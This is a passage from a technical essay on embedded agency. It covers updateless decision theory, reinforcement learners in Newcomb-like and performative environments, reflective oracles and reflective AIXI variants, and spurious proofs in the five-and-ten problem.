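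Under *updateless* decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever would have seemed best to commit to beforehand. The agent takes one box when the predictor responds to policies. Choosing a policy in advance also earns the full \$1,000 in the contest with the coin and the light, because no policy can change the coin. This is an advantage over CDT and EDT, but the agent still has to know which facts depend on its policy. A policy-evidential agent also chooses a whole policy, but it refuses treatment because it wrongly treats the parasite as depending on that policy.

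Treating each policy as a single action makes the problem ordinary optimisation again, but there are far more policies than actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic policies and infinitely many that randomise. *Embedded Agency* notes that the agent must also foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. Causal theorists can still ask why Alice, who holds a low card and isn't bound to the plan, should keep to it.

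### What learning algorithms settle on

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn the values of actions, so they may settle on a bad policy in such environments. Bell and colleagues investigate this in *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are MDPs whose transitions and rewards may also depend on the policy. Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state. Let $p$ be the probability with which the policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, and the expected rewards are

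$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 5 + 10p \qquad \text{policy as a whole: } 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes looks better by 5, so a learner that compares actions moves towards taking both and ends up with 5. The Bellman optimality equation fails here because the best policy takes an action that isn't the best one given that policy.

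The result is different if the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy that the agent can't reduce by randomising. Bell and colleagues note that this version fits an ordinary MDP. A learner that averages its past rewards would estimate \$900,000 for taking one box and \$101,000 for taking both, so it would take one. Whether Q-learning acts like a one-boxer therefore depends on whether the prediction is tied to the agent's actual action or to the probability of that action.

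Random exploration can't correct the error in the policy version, because the predictor still expects the usual behaviour during a rare experiment. *Embedded Agency* describes a security guard whose employer can read his program. He may benefit from stealing once at random, because the employer can't foresee it. He would lose his job if he stole regularly, but he never learns this from the experiments.

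A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it selects is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes qualifies. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy if it comes to choose the actions with the highest estimated values and those estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the accuracy condition if they explore forever, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy. If exploration stops, the learner can also get stuck taking one box because it no longer tests taking both.

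At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists in every continuous environment of this kind, but there may be several, and some may perform poorly. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent with the same policy, and both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

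A learner may also never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits in the city where he expects the agent to be, and the agent earns 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward except for occasional experiments, so it never mixes evenly and never settles. As its experiments become rarer, Death predicts it almost perfectly and its reward approaches 0.

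*Softmax* learners choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, so they can mix actions. In a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In simulations, softmax learners usually found this policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never settle on a policy. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −10, simulated ε-greedy agents cycled between the moves, and the cycles kept getting longer.

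In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies worst-case planning to Newcomb-like problems.

### Retraining in a world that reacts

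Machine learning researchers who have no interest in predictors or mysterious boxes study the same dependence, because deployed systems change the behaviour of their users. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let each policy $\pi$ produce its own MDP, $M(\pi)$. They distinguish two kinds of good policy:

- a *performatively optimal* policy earns the most in the MDP that it produces;
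- a *performatively stable* policy is the best policy for the MDP that it produces, when other policies are tried in that same MDP.

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is optimal and taking both is stable. Stability, as Mandal and colleagues define it, is essentially what Bell and colleagues call ratifiability. It is therefore odd that Mandal and colleagues say the random responses in Bell and colleagues' work don't lead to a notion of equilibrium.

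Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $1/2 - \epsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $1/2 + \epsilon\theta$. Always taking $b$ is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time earns $1/2 + \epsilon/8$ per step, because taking the less rewarding action some of the time raises the reward for $b$.

Engineers often respond to a changed environment by retraining the agent on it and deploying the new policy, which may change the environment again. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges to a stable policy if the rewards and transitions change only gradually as the policy changes, and if the training objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. But the required penalty can be very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.9, and a sensitivity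 to the policy of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the theorem requires a penalty weight of nearly 2 million, while the total reward is at most 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Training would then push the agent almost exclusively to spread its visits evenly. This is a worst-case guarantee, and retraining may work with a much smaller penalty in practice.

In later work, *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adjust over several deployments instead of all at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result beyond small tables of states and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes all earlier methods for finding a stable but suboptimal policy,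 and aims directly for the optimal one.

The assumption of gradual change is hard to check, and it can fail badly when the environment contains people or programs that respond strategically. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops this assumption by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture in each episode. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule then always reaches local stability, even if the environment responds in sudden jumps. Local stability gives little weight to states that the current policies rarely visit, so it can miss a better plan that visits them. Global stability compares the mixture with all other policies. Mandal constructs an environment in which one mixture is perfectly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

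To get close to global stability, he assumes a limit $\epsilon_P$ on how far the transition probabilities can range. The remaining shortfall is then at most proportional to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. No algorithm with the same kind of feedback can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. These two expressions differ by a factor of 100 when the discount is 0.9, so it remains unclear how much better an algorithm could do.

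Environments most often react to an agent because they contain other learners. From one agent's point of view, the rules keep changing because the others are adjusting to it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that standard model-free methods are poorly suited to this because they improve a policy using past data, from when the other agents behaved differently. Mandal shows that several learners can still reach local stability together without any assumption about the environment or the game, but his guarantee of global stability covers only games in which a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its policy. Some methods instead predict how the other agents will learn. According to Meulemans and colleagues, these methods often assume that the others aren't making the same kind of prediction. Without that assumption, each agent's predictions have to account for the predictions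 the others are making about it.

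## Can an agent include itself in its model of the world?

If two copies of AIXI play a repeated game, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of worlds to which it gives any weight, includes only computable environments. AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world with a second AIXI in it is outside both players' hypothesis classes.

Computable agents run into a similar problem. If each player predicts its opponent by running the opponent's program, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups is poisoned by working out what his opponent expects him to think. One player can avoid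 the problem by being more powerful than the other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. But two players can't each be more powerful than the other, and an agent that models itself can't be more powerful than what it models.

### A grain of truth

If a Bayesian agent gives the true world an initial weight of $w$, its expected prediction loss over its entire life is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where giving a probability of 1/2 to something certain is a loss of one bit. With a weight of one in a million, the expected total loss is at most about 20 bits. Since the agent makes infinitely many predictions, nearly all of them must be nearly perfect, even in a world that keeps changing. If the agent gives the true world zero weight, there is no such limit.

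In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that repeat forever, in which each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. They said a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. If all the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The players don't have to look for an equilibrium for this to happen.

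But each player's best response depends on its beliefs, and that response must be among the strategies the other players consider possible. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets this condition. The players consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, it has a best response of the same kind.

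If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer always contains a player's best strategy. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A patient player thinks its opponent is 60% likely to defect from step 5 onwards and 40% likely to play tit-for-tat. Its best plan is to defect at step 5 and see what the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates at that step, it must be playing tit-for-tat, so the player accepts one round of punishment and returns to cooperating. The enlarged class does not contain this plan.

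Adding the missing strategy to the class may not help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a larger class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing from the class. The class needs to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it. The set of all strategies has this property, but it is too large for any player to give every strategy a positive weight.

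The economist John Nachbar showed how demanding this is. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. If both players were predictable and learned to predict each other, each would win every round, which is impossible. For repeated games like this one, Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

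- the players learn to predict each other;
- the class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions;
- for every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability;
- every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

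A solution came from the *oracle*, an imaginary device in computer science that a program can consult on questions it can't answer itself, such as whether another program ever halts. Ordinarily, an oracle only answers questions about programs that don't use it. Questions about programs that do use it require a stronger oracle, questions about programs that use the stronger oracle require an even stronger one, and so on forever. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

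Let $T$ be a machine that can toss coins and consult the oracle, and let $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ be the probability that it outputs 1 on input $x$. A question consists of a machine, an input and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and it asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle has to obey two rules:

$$\lambda(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer yes}$$

$$\lambda(0 \mid x) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer no}$$

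If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

This freedom avoids the obvious paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The machine outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

- If $1-a$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then $a = 1$ and the machine never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
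- If $1-a$ is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then $a = 0$ and the machine always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-a$ is exactly 1/2, neither rule applies, so the oracle may answer yes half the time, which gives $a = 1/2$ as required.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with a fair coin toss. If the machine's query uses 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives $a = 0.3$. The machine can't make the oracle wrong because it can't predict the coin toss.

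The oracle must also handle machines that might never finish. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, it must also switch from yes to no at a single point in between, such as 0.42. Another machine can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval. The oracle has in effect divided the missing 20% between the two outputs, so the machine now represents a complete strategy that chooses 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.58. Since this works for every machine, a player can list all the machines, give each a weight, and so have a belief about every strategy that uses the oracle.

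Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle can't be used to decide whether programs halt. They also found one that is computable in the limit. Their construction lists all possible questions to the oracle. At stage $k$, a program searches for answers to the first $k$ questions, with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks their consistency by running the machines in those questions for $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, the answers converge to those of a true reflective oracle.

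### Players that can predict each other

To pick an action, an agent needs to compare values. It could calculate the values of two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to more and more decimal places, but if they are equal it would never finish. A reflective oracle solves this. With values between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\,\big]$$

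and asks whether this is above 1/2. If the actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because either action is optimal.

In matching pennies, the outcome depends on how the oracle breaks these ties. If it favoured heads for the first player, the second player would exploit this, and heads and tails would no longer have equal value for the first player. In the equilibrium of a single round, the oracle has to toss a fair coin for each player, much as it does for the contrary machine.

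The strategies available to machines with the same reflective oracle thus form a class of the required kind. Leike and colleagues showed that this class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for a very wide range of weights over the class itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result in terms of environments: an agent that considers every environment computable with the oracle has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. A version of AIXI built on this class is called *reflective AIXI*, and two such agents can learn to predict each other.

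Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class fails his third condition. One strategy, at step $t$, queries the oracle about machine number $t$ in the list of all machines and does the opposite of the predicted action. Every deterministic strategy is at some position $t$ in the list, so the two strategies are certain to disagree at step $t$.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If somebody adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise. The players then can't be rational and also learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that two values are exactly equal. This reply is valid, but it means that the oracle both answers the players'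 questions and fine-tunes their beliefs so that they are willing to randomise.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say it didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one by constructing a suitable belief for each player, then show that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

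If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. A Bayesian agent that thinks an untested button could destroy it may never press the button, and so never learn that the button gives a high reward. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one world at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then draws again. Eventually it draws a world where the button is safe. If all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

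That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent's strategy with the best strategy from its present situation. If an agent has pressed a destructive button and now gets no reward whatever it does, it still counts as optimal.

The players also need to share an oracle, because reflective oracles may differ in how they break ties and fill in missing probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider the assumption more reasonable for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

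### Self-AIXI

An agent may also be uncertain about its own future behavior. AIXI isn't, since its formula simply assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict what it will do. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be running, and it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

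Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and later behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent maximizes only over its next action, whereas AIXI's formula also maximizes over each later one.

Suppose planting a seed gives a reward of $-1$ today and harvesting it tomorrow gives a reward of 3. AIXI assumes that it will harvest, so planting is worth 2. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 50% chance that it will harvest, planting is worth $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, and it still plants. The next day it harvests, because that is the better action, and its self-model improves. As its predictions come to reflect its own choices, choosing one step at a time can gradually turn into long-term planning. MuZero, the game-playing program, works similarly, by training a network to predict the moves that its search selects. But if Self-AIXI initially predicts only a 20%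 chance that it will harvest, planting is worth $-0.4$, so it doesn't plant and never learns that it would have harvested.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's class of policies contains the policy it is actually running. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, with the agent itself as the other player. Catt and colleagues didn't construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have each since shown that reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption restricts how the agent would behave in situations its policy normally avoids, and according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any choice of classes satisfies it.

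Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. It treats its own actions as evidence about which policy it is running, but not about the environment.

### Joint AIXI

The more direct approach is to use one model for everything. *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter introduced in 2025, treats the history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). It gives weight to every program that might produce the whole sequence. Each program $i$ starts with a weight $w_i$ and gives a probability $\nu_i(ha)$ to the history $h$ followed by the agent's latest action $a$. Its weight then becomes

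$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(ha)}$$

so a program gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well. This makes Joint AIXI evidential, like the agents that take one box in Newcomb's problem.

For example, suppose Joint AIXI gives two programs equal weight. In the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and pressing it gives a reward with probability 0.8. In the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. When Joint AIXI considers pressing the button, the first program's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it puts the chance of a reward at $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. An agent that didn't treat its own action as evidence would put the chance at 0.5.

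Researchers had long assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter give a precise example in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as the reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's model never reliably assigns high probability to the next reward equaling the action, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to 0. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because its model class includes a short program for "the reward copies the action", and that program keeps at least its initial weight as long as it predicts correctly.

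The failure arises because some programs stop producing output, so the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one, and 0.399 to the possibility that the sequence ends here. *Normalisation* divides the first two numbers by their sum, which raises the correct one to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalisation, the model learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does. It follows that in the copying world, the original model had almost ruled out a wrong reward but still gave probability to the sequence ending early. Whether normalisation is enough for environments that involve chance remains an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

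They also stress that the failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions. The sequence that defeats the model isn't computable, and Joint AIXI might never produce it. In the copying world, any sensible agent would choose 1 every time, and the universal distribution learns this simple sequence quickly. The theorem shows that Joint AIXI has no guarantee covering all action sequences, but it doesn't show that Joint AIXI would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

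Reflective AIXI doesn't need to assume the worst about its own actions, because they come from a strategy in its class. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they found.

### Beliefs about universes

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model for actions and percepts, and work out what happens when several such agents meet. Their agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which combines an environment with the policy of the agent inside it, so another agent in the environment can be a copy of the agent or have learned from the same data. As in Joint AIXI, the agent updates its weights on these universes using both its actions and its percepts.

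They measure the *functional similarity* between a policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ around it by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the weight of the universe that combines the two, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. If $S$ is 0 for every universe, the agent learns nothing about the environment from its own actions, and it behaves like a dualistic agent. A preference for short programs makes $S$ positive on average. For example, two unrelated players with 100-bit programs take about 200 bits to describe, but if the second is a copy of the first, 110 bits might be enough. That makes a universe with this pair of twins about $2^{90}$ times as likely in advance as one with a particular pair of unrelated programs of that length.

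Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies that don't know they are copies. Each cares only about the present round, so neither has reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. The payoffs are the same as before, and $q$ is the probability an agent currently gives to "my opponent is a copy of me". Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff, and the agent's own cooperation makes the opponent's cooperation more likely by $q$, because a copy would do the same. The agent therefore cooperates if $2q > 1$.

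Suppose each agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is a copy of itself, and that otherwise the opponent's strategy is drawn independently from the same pool. Against a defector, 5% of the strategies in this pool never stop defecting. At each step, half of the other strategies that are still defecting switch to cooperation.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a random strategy would still match | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next move |
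|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | cooperate |

Each matching move is evidence that the opponent is a copy. After four rounds the evidence is strong enough that both agents cooperate in the fifth. That match raises the probability to 79%, and they cooperate from then on. If they had started with a probability of 4% instead of 10%, it would never have risen above about 45%, and they would have defected forever even though they are identical.

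Both outcomes are what Meulemans and colleagues call *subjective embedded equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, with its own action counted as evidence, and those beliefs correctly predict what will actually happen. They prove that, for any desired precision, the agents' play eventually comes that close to such an equilibrium, with a probability as near to 1 as desired. The theorem has these conditions:

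- the game repeats forever, and every agent sees all moves and knows its own payoffs;
- each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about its real universe, which includes its own policy;
- each agent gives a positive probability to every possible history and action, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*.

"Subjective" here means that beliefs have to be right only about what happens, so an agent may have false beliefs about actions it never takes. This does little harm in repeated games between dualistic agents, where Kalai and Lehrer showed that play still closely resembles a Nash equilibrium. In more general environments, where agents also have to learn which actions are rewarded, an agent can permanently avoid a good action because it wrongly expects it to lead to disaster.

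Meulemans and colleagues also define an objective version, the *embedded equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium assumes that if one agent changed its action, the others wouldn't change theirs. An embedded equilibrium instead uses a list of possible universes, with probabilities that all agents accept, to predict how the others would act if one agent deviated. If the list contains only universes where twins act alike, cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium. Under further conditions, the embedded agents converge to an embedded equilibrium. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to supply the list, and a different list can make defection the better choice.

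They show that reflective oracles can provide the grain of truth needed for a prior over every computable universe. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that gives consistent predictions even about universes where agents use that same predictor.

### How embedded are these agents?

Reflective AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues can consider hypotheses about worlds that contain them, which AIXI could not. In other respects they resemble Alexei more than Emmy. Their universes are probability distributions over sequences of actions and percepts drawn from fixed sets. Every percept includes a reward, which arrives intact. A universe can contain a stone that breaks the agent's camera, but the agent will still receive a percept at every step and choose from the same actions.

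The environment also can't easily take over the agent's decisions. An agent that follows the best response in these universes assumes it will be free to choose each of its later actions. Given the flask of whisky from the gridworld, it would plan as though it would stay sober, just as Q-learning did. Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that plan only a few steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do after that. These could do better, because if the agent has staggered after drinking before, its self-model can predict that it will stagger again.

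Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that one can always construct a dualistic agent that acts exactly like their embedded agent with full planning. The construction treats the embedded agent's predictions of percepts, given the history and the latest action, as a single fixed environment. They argue that this hides a real difference, because the embedded agent is uncertain about which universe it is in, while the dualistic agent is certain of its environment. The difference would affect the behavior of agents that explore by sampling from their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. For an agent that only plans optimally, though, embeddedness affects how it arrives at its predictions but not how it acts.

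The most serious limitation is that Reflective AIXI assumes unlimited computation. It improves on AIXI in that a program can approximate its behavior better and better if it runs long enough, which no program can do for AIXI. But Wyeth and Hutter still describe it as computationally unbounded, so they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent with unlimited time gains nothing from a faster version of itself. Unlike Emmy, it can also consider every universe in its class at once.

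Finally, an agent that predicts itself well has trouble evaluating the actions it doesn't expect to take. If its policy is deterministic, its self-model converges to certainty, and in the limit every action except one has probability 0. Bayes' rule then can't be used to predict what would follow from the other actions, because that would require dividing by 0. The grain of uncertainty prevents this at every finite step, but the agent must still compare its options using predictions conditioned on events that it considers less and less likely.

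## How can an agent evaluate actions it knows it will not take?

An MDP lists what may happen after every action in every state, including actions that no sensible agent would take. An agent that predicts itself instead has one set of probabilities for everything that will happen, including its own action, and has to work out from them what each action would lead to. This can fail even when the choice is easy, as in the *five-and-ten problem*, where an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

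Standard probability theory gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. An agent that knows its own program therefore also knows the program's output, i.e. its own action $A$. Suppose it is going to take the \$10. As with any agent whose self-model has become certain, the expected payoff from the other action then involves dividing by 0:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A = 5] = \frac{\sum_u u\, P(U = u,\, A = 5)}{P(A = 5)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

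This seems harmless as long as the agent takes the \$10. But if it is going to take the \$5, the value of taking the \$10 is undefined, and the agent can't discover its mistake. Counting undefined values as 0 doesn't help, because whichever bill the agent is certain to take then gets the higher value. An agent that is certain to take the \$5 assigns a value of 5 to taking the \$5 and 0 to taking the \$10.

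### Löb's theorem and the smaller bill

An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities avoids the division. *Embedded Agency* describes one that has the source code of both itself and its universe. The universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. One would expect it to find no such proof, yet if it searches for long enough it always takes the \$5.

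The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. Write $\vdash P$ if the system proves $P$, and $\Box P$ for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of $P$ exists. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

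By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only for statements $P$ that it can already prove. This is surprising because the formula means only that $P$ is true if the system can prove it, and one might expect a good system to prove that for every $P$.

Now let $P$ be the statement that taking the \$5 pays 5 and taking the \$10 pays nothing:

$$P:\quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

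1. Suppose that $P$ is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof (or another one with $x > y$), so it takes the \$5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the \$10, so "$A = 10$" is false. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
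6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs, which the agent's formal system can reason about. The system can therefore prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. The agent has made no logical error and believes nothing false, so thinking for longer won't help it. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* traces the problem to a hidden rule in the agent's program, "if I can prove I will take \$5, then I'll take \$5". The program contains this rule because $P$ follows if the agent can prove that it will take the \$5. By Löb's theorem, an agent with such a rule will take the action, even though a proof that one will do something isn't a reason to do it.

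The agent searches for the wrong kind of statement. It needs a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if it took the \$10. The arrow in $P$ is weaker, because it holds automatically for any action the agent doesn't take.

### Changing the search

The program above treats the two bills unequally, because a proof can only lead it to take the \$5. If the roles were reversed, the same argument would make it take the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant therefore also consider an agent that searches for proofs of what both actions pay, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. In this universe the agent takes the \$10, since a proof of a few lines shows that each bill pays its face value. But suppose we replace the universe with a program that provably does the same thing but is much harder to analyse. That proof gets longer, but the spurious one barely does, because it bypasses the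 universe's complicated workings, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't reliably help either. If the limit is very low, the agent finds no proof and takes the default bill, which is the right one only because the programmer chose it. At higher limits the problem can return, because *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Critch was mainly interested in a case where the circularity is useful. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and with enough resources the programs find it.

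Another repair is the *chicken rule*, discussed in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. If the agent proves that it will take one bill, it takes the other. This breaks the argument at step 2, because the system can no longer rule out that the agent proves it will take the \$5 and so takes the \$10. To rule that out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this strength can do.

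However, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that defying such proofs leads to another problem, called the *troll bridge*. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a result of an inconsistency in the agent's logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and the explosion −10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to the explosion. It would then cross only if the chicken rule forced it to, which requires a proof that it won't cross. If it did cross, its system would have proved that it wouldn't, which a finite calculation refutes. The system would therefore be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to the explosion would thus make that claim true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore stays put, even though its logic is consistent and it could have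 crossed safely.

A subtler approach, which Garrabrant proposed as an informal conjecture, uses proof lengths to decide which counterfactuals are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests the conjecture on an agent that would take a certain action and earn nothing from it if the agent's theory were inconsistent. The conjecture then implies that the action would have earned 0, much as in the troll's case.

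### Uncertainty and the cosmic ray

Perhaps no real agent can be certain of its own action. It may know its program perfectly and still not know whether its hardware will run the program correctly. Every action then has a positive probability, so conditioning on an action never requires dividing by zero.

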